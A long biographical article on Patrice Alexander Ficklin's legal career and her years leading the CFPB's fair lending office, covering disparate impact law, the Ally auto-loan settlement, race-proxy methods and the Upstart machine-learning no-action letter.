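# The career of Patrice Alexander Ficklin, first fair lending director of the CFPB

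## Legal training and work before 2011

Patrice Alexander Ficklin is an American lawyer who founded the fair lending office of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that Congress created in 2010 to oversee consumer finance. She led the office, which deals with the laws that forbid lenders to discriminate, from May 2011 until July 2024. In those years lenders began using machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and her office had to work out how existing rules applied to them, which is why readers interested in credit algorithms come across her name. *Patrice Alexander Ficklin*, from FinRegLab, a research center on finance and technology, pairs her biography with a CFPB post on artificial intelligence in underwriting, the step at which a lender decides whether to lend.

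She came to the subject as a lawyer, after more than fifteen years of work on employment, housing and credit.

### The law she worked with

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, from the first inquiry to the handling of a default. It covers mortgages, credit cards, car loans and loans to businesses. Congress passed it in 1974 to deal with discrimination by sex or marital status, and two years later added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B, the detailed rule that puts the act into practice, and was responsible for it until July 2011, when authority passed to the new CFPB (*Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011). The bureau reissued the text almost unchanged. Mortgage lenders must also obey the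 Fair Housing Act, which has its own, overlapping list of protected traits.

In the Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (1994), ten federal agencies explained how they would apply both statutes, and their account held throughout Ficklin's career. The simpler kind of violation, disparate treatment, is treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. A lender can commit it without feeling any prejudice. In one of the agencies' examples, a white couple and a minority couple each apply for a car loan, and each has a damaging entry in their credit report. The lender discusses the entry with the white couple, learns that it is a mistake and makes the loan. It rejects the minority couple without discussing their entry with them.

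Disparate impact is harder, and it matters more for credit models. Here the lender applies one neutral policy to everybody, but the policy falls more heavily on a protected group. That alone does not break the law. A claim goes through three steps:

1. Somebody must show the harm with facts, usually statistics. A general impression that a policy hurts a group will not do.
2. The lender may then justify the policy by business necessity. Cost and profitability can count, but the need must be real and not speculative.
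3. Even a justified policy can be unlawful if another one would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. Lawyers call that other policy a less discriminatory alternative.

The agencies' statement includes an example that fits all three steps. A lender that used to judge applicants by net income switches to gross income and treats taxable and untaxed income the same. Older people and people with disabilities are more likely than other applicants to have a lot of untaxed income, so the new rule understates what they can afford.

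In a hypothetical case, a retiree receives $2,000 a month in untaxed benefits and wants a house that will cost her $650 a month. The lender caps housing costs at 28% of income, a ratio that mortgage guidelines suggested at the time, so her cap is $560 and the lender refuses her. A worker who earns $2,000 before tax and takes home $1,600 has the same cap, although he has $400 a month less to spend. If the lender converts her income to its taxable equivalent at the worker's 20% tax rate, it divides $2,000 by 0.8 and gets $2,500. Her cap rises to $700, and she qualifies.

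A lender's refusal of one retiree proves nothing about its policy, but the first step is complete if the lender's files show that the rule excludes older applicants at a higher rate. The agencies thought such a lender would probably fail at the second step. Even if it passed, they thought it would fail at the third because of the conversion, which they called "grossing up".

The retiree also has a right to an adverse action notice, which states a lender's main reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. In her case, the reason would be too little income for the payment. Lenders owe this notice to existing customers too. According to the official commentary in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, a card issuer that closes an account because the customer has moved out of its service area must normally send one. The notice lets the applicant correct an error or see what to change, and it requires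 the lender to know why it refused. It doesn't settle whether the lender discriminated. Identifying the reason for a refusal is easy with a 28% cap but may not be with a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

This scheme did not exempt credit scoring formulas. Under the Regulation B commentary in force throughout Ficklin's time at the bureau, neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged for their effects. The commentary on this point appears in the legal history in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The bureau, under later leadership, used the 2026 rule to remove disparate impact from Regulation B.

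The disparate impact doctrine had always had a weak spot, because ECOA's text never mentions effects. The Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976, which pointed to Supreme Court decisions on employment, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that reading of ECOA is correct. Within a year of Ficklin's arrival, the CFPB (2012) issued a bulletin reaffirming that it would use the doctrine. Examiners give it less weight in routine bank examinations than the debate might suggest. *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), a manual section from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, repeats the 1994 tests and several of the same examples, but its procedures call for examiners to recognize disparate impact when they come across it, not to plan their work around it.

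### Georgetown, Harvard and a Washington law firm

Ficklin graduated from Georgetown University and Harvard Law School. Her official biographies give no years for either degree.

She then practiced at Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a large Washington firm that is now WilmerHale. *Treasury Department Announces Senior Leadership Hires for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which announced her hiring, lists her fields there as financial institutions regulation, civil litigation, complex corporate transactions and employment law. Most of this was general training for a business lawyer, but employment law has a special connection with discrimination. The effects test in Regulation B comes from two employment cases, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), and a lawyer practicing employment law in the 1990s would have learned the reasoning there before seeing it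 applied to lending.

At the firm, she also worked on a major civil rights case, *Adarand Constructors v. Peña*, which concerned federal programs that favored minority-owned firms in public contracting. According to HOPE Global Forums' *Patrice Ficklin*, the fullest of her biographies, she co-wrote a brief to the Supreme Court for several prominent civil rights organizations. They filed as amici curiae, or "friends of the court", who are not parties to a case but may offer arguments because the ruling will affect them. Lone Dissent's list of the briefs includes one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the American Civil Liberties Union and others. This may well be hers, though the list does not include lawyers' names.

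In June 1995 the Supreme Court ruled against the programs' defenders, holding that federal affirmative action based on race must meet "strict scrutiny", the most demanding constitutional test, as a Justice Department memorandum on the site Midpage (1995) explained to government lawyers that month. The brief is an early sign of Ficklin's interest in civil rights and places her at the firm by early 1995. It concerned what government may do to help minority businesses, not how private lenders may treat applicants.

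### Fannie Mae, 1997 to 2009

Ficklin spent about twelve years at Fannie Mae, a company chartered by Congress that buys mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. Many lenders make only loans they can sell, so Fannie Mae's published guidelines for the loans it will buy have a wide effect on who gets a mortgage. For the first part of her time there, Ficklin's work had little to do with borrowers.

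She directed the department that handled employees' grievances, ran the corporate ethics program, conducted internal investigations and rewrote the standards for performance reviews. She also designed and introduced an arbitration program for employees. Employees had to take complaints to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker, before going to court, but did not have to accept the result.

Court records describe a program that fits this description, Fannie Mae's Dispute Resolution Policy. The company introduced it on March 16, 1998, soon after she joined. Four days earlier, an employee, Emmanuel Bailey, had filed a complaint of race and gender discrimination with the company's Office of Corporate Justice. His lawyer later wrote that he had chosen the date to avoid the new policy. When Bailey sued, Fannie Mae asked the courts to send him to arbitration first. The federal appeals court in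 Washington refused in *Bailey v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (FindLaw), holding that Bailey had never agreed to the policy and that he did not accept it merely by continuing to come to work.

Judge Gladys Kessler (2013), in *Skrynnikov v. Federal National Mortgage Assoc*, sent to arbitration the claims of a former analyst who had joined later, because he had accepted the policy in writing when he took the job. Neither decision names Ficklin, and her biographies do not name the policy, so only the matching description and date link her to it. If the program was hers, it held up in court for new hires but failed against at least one existing employee on the question of consent.

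She later moved to the company's fair lending team, where she advised the home mortgage and credit policy divisions on predatory lending, fair lending and fair housing. According to HOPE Global Forums, she also worked to extend mortgage credit to "thin- and no-file borrowers", people about whom the credit bureaus hold few or no records. Often they have borrowed little, or have paid rent and bills in ways that no bureau tracks. Standard credit scoring works badly for them or cannot score them at all. A lender that wants to serve them needs other evidence that they will repay, and must then check whether using that evidence leads to discrimination.

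Press accounts differ on how long she held her legal title at Fannie Mae. American Banker's *Patrice Ficklin, CFPB's head of fair lending, to leave for Fannie Mae*, published in 2024, describes her as associate general counsel there "for nearly a dozen years". HousingWire, a news site for the mortgage industry, dates the title from 2002, which would make it about seven years. The 2002 date is more likely, because a biography from her next job, Arizent's *Patrice Alexander Ficklin*, refers to "a wide variety of legal and non-legal roles" at Fannie Mae, and an associate general counsel is unlikely to have run a grievance department. American Banker seems to have applied her last title to her whole stay of about a dozen years, and its figure probably overstates her fair lending practice by several years.

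### Ruling on Black farmers' claims

Ficklin also judged claims of lending discrimination. *Pigford v. Glickman* was a class action by Black farmers against the US Department of Agriculture, which lends to farmers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pigford Cases*, the suit claimed that the department had discriminated by race and failed to investigate complaints properly between 1983 and 1997. A federal judge approved a settlement on April 14, 1999, and each farmer then had to choose between two ways to make a claim.

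Under Track A, a farmer who could meet a light burden of proof received $50,000 and relief from debt. Track B had no limit on damages, but the farmer had to show that discrimination was more likely than not in a one-day hearing before an arbitrator, which the court opinion in vLex's *Pigford v. Vilsack* calls a "mini-trial". A farmer who lost under Track B could not fall back on Track A, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Pigford v. Glickman*. By the end of 2011, 104 Track B claimants had won. They were 62% of all Track B claimants, who therefore numbered only about 170, compared with more than 22,000 farmers eligible under Track A.

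Ficklin presided over some of the mini-trials, ruled on several farmers' claims under ECOA and awarded damages. Judge Friedman's order in *Pigford v. Veneman* names Michael K. Lewis as the Arbitrator for the case. Ficklin was not in charge of the process but evidently heard a share of the claims. Her biographies give no year for this work, but it must have come after the settlement of April 1999 and, since they present it as earlier experience, before she joined the bureau in May 2011. She worked at Fannie Mae for most of that period.

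She used documents and testimony to decide whether officials had wronged a particular farmer over a particular loan, rather than to judge a formula. The experience is relevant to her later career mainly because few regulators have had to decide for themselves whether the evidence of discrimination was good enough and how much the injury was worth in dollars.

### Relman, Dane & Colfax, 2009 to 2011

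In 2009 Ficklin became counsel at Relman, Dane & Colfax, a civil rights law firm. The same year she joined the Maryland Higher Education Commission, which sets state policy for colleges and career schools. While at the firm, she also sat on the board of a credit union.

At Relman, she supported the work of civil rights groups and helped mortgage lenders and the companies that collect mortgage payments comply with ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. She also worked with schools, individuals and policymakers. A civil rights group wants to know whether a lender's practice is unlawful and how to prove it, while a lender wants to find the problem first and fix it. A lawyer who advises both learns what lenders are able to test and what they would prefer not to test.

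In her 2024 interview with American Banker, Ficklin recalled hearing "deep resistance" at conferences, during her years as a private-sector attorney, to fair lending compliance systems beyond mortgage origination, such as in car finance or credit cards. ECOA had covered those products since the 1970s. She said the industry still thought of fair lending in 2011 as a mortgage matter, and mostly one for banks.

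Ficklin's thin-file work at Fannie Mae was the part of her career before 2011 closest to the later disputes over credit models. It raised the same problem of how to judge people whom the usual data leave out, and she did it alongside the staff who wrote credit policy. However, the published record of this work is only half a sentence long, and none of her biographies mentions her building, testing or auditing a scoring model. Her demonstrated expertise when the bureau hired her was in discrimination law, which she had practiced by advising lenders, supporting their critics and judging individual claims.

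## Founding and running the CFPB's fair lending office

In May 2011 Elizabeth Warren, the presidential adviser setting up the CFPB from inside the Treasury Department, announced that Ficklin would be its Assistant Director for Fair Lending. The bureau did not yet have its legal powers, so Ficklin started as a Treasury employee on a 30-month appointment. In the Treasury's announcement, Warren said the new office would provide "oversight and enforcement" of the laws on fair access to credit. She took the phrase almost word for word from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the bureau.

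Congress gave the office four functions in that act:

- to oversee and enforce the bureau's fair lending laws
- to coordinate that work with other federal agencies and the states
- to promote compliance and education together with industry and advocates
- to report to Congress every year

However, the U.S. Code's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2011) gives the office "such powers and duties as the Director may delegate", and the same goes for the assistant director who heads it. Congress guaranteed that the office would exist but left its strength largely to whoever ran the bureau. In 2011, nobody had much reason to worry about that arrangement.

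### Beyond mortgages and banks

Warren asked each new office head to sketch a vision. Ficklin told American Banker in 2024 that she had wanted the bureau to apply fair lending law to every kind of credit and to nonbanks, meaning lenders that take no deposits, where regulators had paid little attention. She had also wanted it to use every tool Congress had provided: education, rules, guidance, examinations, research and lawsuits.

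Ficklin's early public statements support this recollection, though she gave it thirteen years later and people tend to remember having planned what they went on to do. In the CFPB's *Addressing credit discrimination*, a post she signed while the office was new, she named car loans, student loans and credit cards alongside mortgages and listed much the same tools.

The CFPB published its bulletin on disparate impact on April 18, 2012, presenting it as a response to "recent inquiries" and adding no new duties for lenders. Ficklin signed a plainer companion piece, CFPB's *Fair Notice on Fair Lending*, in which she promised to "use every tool at our disposal" and again listed the products beyond mortgages. Several readers who worked in lending were unimpressed, including one who commented that in 27 years he had never turned anyone down except for bad credit or poor qualifications.

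Hours after the bulletin was released, Ficklin outlined her priorities at a conference in Washington. She had assigned a member of her staff to every examination of a bank or nonbank, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB's Fair Lending Chief Outlines Enforcement Priorities, More*. Her office was leading fair lending enforcement jointly with the bureau's Office of Enforcement and was talking to the Justice Department about joint cases. The bureau must refer a lender to the department when it finds a "pattern or practice" of discrimination.

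The examinations followed the vision closely, but Ficklin's rulemaking was more traditional. The main project she described was expanding the data that mortgage lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The bureau finished the rule in October 2015, and most of it took effect in January 2018, according to *Fair Lending* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The rule required lenders to report borrowers' ages and credit scores, among other things, which made it easier for examiners to compare lenders' loan pricing.

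### Dealer markup

Car loans were the main test of whether the office could work outside mortgages. Car buyers often get credit through the dealer, who passes the application to a bank or finance company. That lender sets a "buy rate" based on the buyer's credit risk. The dealer may then add a markup, writing the contract at a higher rate, and the lender gives the dealer some or all of the extra revenue.

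Suppose the lender's buy rate is 5% on a five-year, $20,000 loan, and the dealer charges the buyer 7%. The monthly payment rises from about $377 to $396, and the buyer pays roughly $1,100 more over the life of the loan. Another buyer with the same credit record might get the loan at 5%, and neither would know about the other's loan.

The bureau set out its position in a bulletin on indirect auto lending, which Goodwin's *House Report Targets CFPB Indirect Auto Lending Policies* (2015) dates to March 21, 2013. The bureau would hold lenders accountable for discriminatory markups that dealers chose, reasoning that the lenders had given dealers both the freedom to add a markup and a financial reason to do so. Under this theory, a lender could be accountable even if nobody there knew a customer's race.

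### Estimating race from a name and an address

Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race outside mortgage lending, so an examiner checking whether Black borrowers paid higher markups on car loans has no record of which borrowers were Black. The bureau used a proxy method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Marc Elliott and colleagues had published in a health research journal in 2009. The bureau explained its version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

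The analyst looks up the borrower's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic groups. For example, 73% of people named Smith are white. The analyst then finds the small census area that contains the borrower's address and calculates what fraction of each group's national adult population lives there. The analyst combines the two using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

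In an invented case with only two groups, a borrower's surname gives a 40% chance of belonging to the first group and a 60% chance of belonging to the second. Members of the first group are three times as likely to live in the borrower's neighborhood as members of the second. The analyst multiplies 40 by 3 to get 120 and leaves the 60 unchanged. The first group's share of the total is 120 out of 180, so the estimated chance that the borrower belongs to it rises from 40% to 67%.

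The bureau used the 67% directly in its statistics instead of counting the borrower as a full member of the first group. In a headcount, the borrower would add 0.67 to that group and 0.33 to the other.

To see how well this worked, the bureau ran the method on 190,435 mortgage applications, where applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Reported share | Estimated share | Correlation with reported race |
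|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.77 |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 0.81 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.83 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.05 |

A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. For Black applicants, the correlation was 0.40 using surname alone and 0.58 using address alone, so combining them was a real improvement. The method barely works for the two smallest groups. It also overestimated the number of Black applicants by about a fifth. The bureau suggested this was because the census covers everybody, while mortgage applicants are whiter than the population. Car buyers differ from both groups, and the test could not show how large the error would be for them.

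The multiplication is also flawed because it treats surname and neighborhood as independent pieces of evidence within each group. They often aren't, because families and immigrant communities cluster. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Greengard and Gelman analyzed the resulting bias in 2024 and proposed a correction that uses voter files. That work came a decade after the disputes over car loans.

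### The Ally settlement

The bureau began examining Ally, one of the country's largest indirect auto lenders, in September 2012. On December 20, 2013, it and the Justice Department ordered the company to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. The CFPB said that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than comparable white borrowers between April 2011 and December 2013. The damages averaged about $340 per borrower. Ally also had to monitor its dealers' markups and compensate borrowers every year until the gaps closed, or else stop using discretionary markups.

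The case was the bureau's first action against discrimination in car lending and the federal government's largest settlement of that kind. It is part of Ficklin's record because her office housed the attorneys who handled the bureau's fair lending enforcement, though the director, Richard Cordray, made the decision to bring it.

Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee attacked the case in three staff reports. The committee never officially adopted the first, *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (November 2015), but the report included internal documents that were awkward for the bureau. In a May 2013 draft memo to Cordray, bureau staff wrote that they had "reason to believe that our proxy is less accurate" for some borrowers, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *House GOP Slams CFPB 'Cover Up' Over Indirect Auto Finance Data* (2015). Another 2013 memo warned him of "litigation risks",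 according to PYMNTS's *Did The CFPB Strong-Arm Ally Bank Into A Settlement*. The Republicans also argued that Ally had been in no position to fight the case because it needed regulators' approval to restructure its business.

A former Federal Trade Commission lawyer, writing in Hudson Cook's *Congressional Staff Report Reveals Sad Inner Workings of CFPB Fair Lending Attack*, thought his old agency would have refused to authorize such a flimsy case. That seems a little harsh on the memos, since staff are supposed to tell a director where a case is weak, and the CFPB's staff did. But the case settled, so no court tested the weak points.

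The second report, from January 2016, dealt with the harder problem of who should get the money. Probabilities are enough to estimate the gap between groups, but sending checks requires deciding which individuals qualify. The bureau and the Justice Department had disagreed about how to identify minority borrowers, according to American Banker's *House Republicans Demand CFPB, DOJ Halt Payouts from Ally's Settlement*. F&I and Showroom reported that a stricter method would have reached only 36,000 to 143,000 people. The Republicans alleged that the bureau had dropped safeguards so that the number of checks would match its announcement, and that some of the money went to white borrowers.

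Those lower figures do not prove that the bureau had overstated the harm, because strict rules for classifying individuals miss many people who belong to a group. In the bureau's mortgage test, counting only applicants with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic underestimated the Hispanic total by 25%. But paying people based on a guess about their race predictably results in payments to white borrowers, and the Republicans were right to press the point.

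Their third objection, made in the House Financial Services Committee's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III*, was that the bureau had refused to consider lenders' evidence that other factors explained the differences in markup. This may matter more than the proxy, because even with perfect data on race, an analyst must decide which differences between two loans justify a different price.

Cordray told the committee's Democrats, in answer to their questions, that indirect auto lenders had poor compliance programs and that their failure to monitor loans had contributed to discrimination, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Cordray Finds Indirect Auto Lenders Weak on Fair Lending Compliance*. His answer defended bringing cases against the industry but didn't settle how accurate the proxy was. The bureau had already published error figures for the proxy, along with its computer code, in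 2014.

In November 2015 the House voted to rescind the auto bulletin, with 88 Democrats joining 244 Republicans, as the Wall Street Journal's *Consumer Watchdog Pushed Discrimination Case on Vulnerable Firm* reported. In 2018 both chambers passed a resolution disapproving it, and President Trump signed the resolution on May 21. The bulletin, which explained how the bureau would apply ECOA and Regulation B to car lenders, lost all force, but the law itself did not change.

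### Mulvaney's plan

On January 30, 2018, Mick Mulvaney, the bureau's acting director under Trump, emailed all staff that he was moving Ficklin's office out of the division that handled supervision and enforcement. It would join the director's office, alongside the staff who dealt with equal employment and diversity inside the bureau. Its new work would be "advocacy, coordination, and education", according to LexBlog.

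Mulvaney said the change would make the bureau more efficient, effective and accountable. Senior leaders in Ficklin's office had written to him that month to ask for his reasons and objectives, and officials told GAO that he never answered. GAO also found no documents showing that the bureau had used any data or evidence to justify the change. Warren, by then a senator, and her colleague Sherrod Brown later accused the bureau's leaders of disregarding the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act's wording supports them less clearly than they suggested, since it mentions enforcement only among the powers the director "may delegate".

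A dispute with the employees' union held up the plan for months. Meanwhile Ficklin reported to Eric Blankenstein, a political appointee whom Mulvaney had hired to oversee supervision, enforcement and fair lending. The two shared responsibility for discrimination cases.

### The Blankenstein statement

In late September 2018 the Washington Post reported on anonymous blog posts that Blankenstein had written in 2004. In them he claimed that most hate crimes were hoaxes and argued that using a racial slur did not necessarily make someone a racist. The article quoted Ficklin calling him "collegial, thoughtful and meticulous".

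Two days later she withdrew her support in an email to staff. She said Blankenstein had asked for the statement while she was on leave and wanted it by noon if possible, so she had written it without reading the posts. When she read them, they reminded her of arguments she and her colleagues had had with him over actual cases. She accepted that he was entitled to his political views and had authority over policy, but found the tone of the posts "deeply disturbing and offensive". She asked Mulvaney to pause the reorganization, writing that she no longer had faith that the bureau would enforce the fair lending laws under the new structure. National Mortgage News' *Top CFPB official yanks support for political appointee over past writings* quoted the email at length.

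Sending it was a considerable risk for a career official. Mulvaney's chief of staff had asked to speak with Ficklin before she sent it, and she apparently declined, according to The Hill's *Top consumer bureau official blasts colleague over blog posts dismissing racism*. All 17 employees of her office wrote in support.

Mulvaney refused to fire or reassign Blankenstein. He told staff in an email, "I stand by my decision and will proceed accordingly" (National Mortgage Professional, *Mulvaney Stands By CFPB Director in Blogging Furor*, October 3, 2018). Later in October, he asked the inspector general, the independent investigator for the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, to look into the matter.

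The inspector general finished the report in May 2019, and Warren and Brown released a redacted copy that July. Ficklin had told investigators that when Blankenstein asked for the statement, "I didn't feel I could say no", because she needed "to preserve my program". She had been waiting months for him to finish reviewing one of her office's fair lending reports. He returned it at about the time he asked for the statement, and she said he had "gutted" it. Blankenstein said he had asked for a favor, not given an order.

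The inspector general found that Blankenstein "may have abused his authority" and had created the appearance of an ethics violation, but had not coerced her. The report contained no recommendation for action, according to Bangor Daily News' *Trump's former anti-discrimination official may have abused his authority* (2019). American Banker's *Former CFPB official 'may have abused his authority'* adds a finding that he "may have induced" her statement.

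Ficklin's two explanations are compatible. In the email, she blamed the deadline, while she told the investigators that she had feared refusing would hurt her office. The second explanation is more damaging to both her and Blankenstein, since it means that she vouched for him in public partly for tactical reasons. The tactic failed, and the reorganization was complete by the time Blankenstein resigned in May 2019 and moved to the housing department.

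### What her office lost

The plan took effect in January 2019, a year after Mulvaney announced it and a few weeks after Kathy Kraninger succeeded him. The bureau had authorized 38 positions for the office in the 2018 fiscal year. It kept ten of them there, including a vacant one that was soon eliminated, and moved the rest to the supervision and enforcement division.

Ficklin's office lost its enforcement attorneys and its role in advising examiners. It no longer chose which lenders to examine for fair lending, trained the staff who did the examinations, or sat on the committee that recommended whether a violation should lead to an enforcement case. The bureau also disbanded the office's data analysis unit. The office kept research, outreach, the annual report to Congress and most of the contact with other agencies, and could still offer advice on supervision.

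The bureau took no public fair lending enforcement action in 2018 and opened fewer investigations than in any other year from 2014 to 2020. The number of examinations hardly fell, and enforcement recovered somewhat in 2019. GAO thought the reorganization may have contributed to the decline in enforcement, through the loss of specialists and the analysis unit. It is hard to say how much, because the low point came before the transfer was complete, and leaders less willing to pursue such cases would have produced the same figures.

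There is no sign that she regained these powers. In November 2024, four months after she left, the bureau told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed the damage, including a decline in expertise and in the volume of enforcement work, and had added staff and expertise. GAO's account of the letter does not mention returning any authority to the fair lending office. The bureau appears to have rebuilt the work in the divisions where Mulvaney's plan had moved it. If so, Ficklin spent her last five and a half years at the bureau without direct control of examinations or enforcement.

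## How credit algorithms became part of her work, 2017 to 2020

Ficklin's office began working on credit models because lenders could not score many people. In 2015 CFPB researchers estimated that 26 million American adults were "credit invisible", meaning the national credit bureaus had no file on them. Another 19 million had files too thin or too old to produce a reliable score. Together these groups made up about a fifth of adults and were disproportionately Black, Hispanic, low-income or young.

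The bureau repeated these figures for years, but the split between the two groups was wrong. Kambara and Luce found in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (2025) that the original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. They cut the 2010 estimate of people with no record to 13.5 million and raised the estimate of people with unscored files to 29.7 million, which hardly changed the total. By 2020, only 7 million adults had no record, so the true number was probably around 8 million when Ficklin cited 26 million in 2019.

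Lenders build a traditional credit score by using regression to find which features of past borrowers' credit files predicted falling seriously behind within a year or two. That doesn't work for an applicant who has no file. Some lenders argued that they could reach these people with alternative data, such as rent and phone bills, bank account records, education or job history, and with machine learning, which can find patterns that regression misses. The CFPB gave the example of a lender that normally refuses anyone scoring below 620 but might make an exception if other data suggested a lower risk of default.

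In February 2017 the bureau asked the public for evidence about the use of new data and models in lending. CFPB's *Request for Information Regarding Use of Alternative Data and Modeling Techniques* (2017) treated the benefits as unproven and noted that better predictions would raise the price of credit for people who turned out to be worse risks. It also listed dangers, including inaccurate data that consumers could not correct, loss of privacy, and discrimination. But the bureau also wanted to encourage responsible use and lower "unnecessary barriers" to it.

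### Upstart's no-action letter

On September 14, 2017, the bureau issued its first no-action letter. The recipient was Upstart Network, a California company whose online platform uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans. Upstart's model considered applicants' education and employment history as well as their income and credit scores. The no-action letter program was meant for new products, but Upstart had already arranged more than 80,000 loans worth over $1 billion.

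The education data is the clearest reason ECOA was at issue. ECOA does not forbid lenders to ask where an applicant went to college, but colleges differ greatly in racial makeup, so a neutral rule about them can have a disparate impact. According to *CFPB's First No-Action Letter*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Upstart accepted in its application that its model "must avoid unlawful disparate impact" and said its testing had found no violation.

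The letter stated that bureau staff had no present intention to recommend action against the model under ECOA or Regulation B. It was to last three years. In return, Upstart agreed to:

- report the results of its tests for discrimination and for access to credit
- tell the bureau before it made new variables available to the model, and promptly if it faced an investigation or a private lawsuit
- comply with the rules on adverse action notices and tell applicants in plain language what kinds of information it would use

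This was a weak promise. D'Angelo (2017), who signed the letter as head of the supervision, enforcement and fair lending division, wrote that it did not bind the bureau or interpret the law, and that staff could revoke it at any time. Davis Wright Tremaine called the benefits a "slender reed" and noted that the letter never mentioned disparate impact, which was what worried Upstart. The firm also thought that Upstart, which takes no deposits, probably fell outside the bureau's routine supervision. If so, the company had volunteered for oversight that the bureau might not have been able to impose.

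D'Angelo signed the letter, but Ficklin had run the negotiations. "I led the Bureau's engagement with Upstart," she wrote in the CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection, December 2018* (2018). She said she wanted to explore how lenders could use alternative data and still comply with fair lending law.

Her staff had also worked with Project Catalyst, the bureau's program for financial innovators, since it began. They held office hours for companies and talked to candidates for no-action letters, according to the CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2019). In 2018 they monitored Upstart, held a symposium on people without credit scores, and recommended that the bureau review scoring models sold by outside companies.

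### The 2019 results

On August 6, 2019, Ficklin published Upstart's results in a post with Paul Watkins, head of the Office of Innovation, which had taken over Project Catalyst's work. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (Ficklin and Watkins, 2019) explained that Upstart had compared its own model with a hypothetical traditional one that used only ordinary application and credit-file data, with no machine learning. The table shows how Upstart's model differed from the traditional one. APR is the annual percentage rate, the yearly cost of a loan, and FICO is a widely used credit score.

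| Applicants | Approvals | Average APR on approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% more | 16% lower |
| Each racial, ethnic and sex group tested | 23–29% more | 15–17% lower |
| FICO scores from 620 to 660 | About twice as many | Not given |
| Under 25 | 32% more | Not given |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more | Not given |

Upstart also reported that the approval and APR results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under its compliance plan. Ficklin and Watkins disclosed that Upstart had run the simulations and that the bureau had not replicated them. Neither the post nor the letter endorsed the company.

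Two limits of the results deserved more attention in the post. It gave no figure for people without a credit score, who were the reason for the exercise. And applicants with incomes under $50,000 gained only about half as much as applicants overall.

The percentages are also easy to misread because they are relative changes. An average APR of 20% would fall to 16.8%, not to 4%. The post does not include the underlying approval rates, but as a hypothetical example, the traditional model might approve 500 of every 1,000 white applicants and 300 of every 1,000 Black applicants. If Black applicants got the largest reported gain, 29%, and white applicants the smallest, 23%, Upstart's model would approve 387 Black applicants and 615 white ones. The Black approval rate would rise from 60% of the white rate to 63%, but the gap would grow from 200 people per 1,000 to 228.

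So every figure in the post could be right even if Upstart still approved Black applicants far less often than white ones. Upstart had compared its model with an older kind of model. Under the third step of a disparate impact claim, the relevant comparison is with a fairer model that would serve the lender about as well, and nobody had published one.

### How the letter ended

In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, and Democratic senators also wrote to the company with concerns. Upstart then began grouping colleges by their graduates' average income instead of their students' average admission test scores, with an adjustment that put minority-serving colleges, as a group, level with the rest.

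The bureau renewed the letter on November 30, 2020, for another three years and on terms more favorable to Upstart. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the bureau now agreed not to bring an action over the model under ECOA or under its power to stop unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Upstart had to notify the bureau of significant changes to the model.

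In April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart chose to give up the letter instead, and the bureau ended it that June. The company had grown a great deal by then. Its bank partners made 1.3 million loans in 2021, worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB.

In the termination order, the bureau stated that it "has not performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether the model violated ECOA. Almost five years after the first letter, it still had no view on the question that had led Upstart to apply. The bureau's new leaders had reason to distance themselves from the letter, but the statement is consistent with what Ficklin and Watkins wrote in 2019 about unreplicated tests.

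### What the outside monitor found

A private law firm examined Upstart's lending more closely. On December 1, 2020, Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization, that Relman Colfax would do the testing. Ficklin had worked at the firm when it had a longer name, but she had left more than nine years before the agreement and was not a party to it.

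The monitor began by looking for close proxies, variables that help a model mostly because they stand in for a protected trait. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reported no strong evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. The method could not rule out proxies that the model might create by combining inputs.

However, Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often, by a statistically and practically significant margin. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quoted the company's reply that this was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

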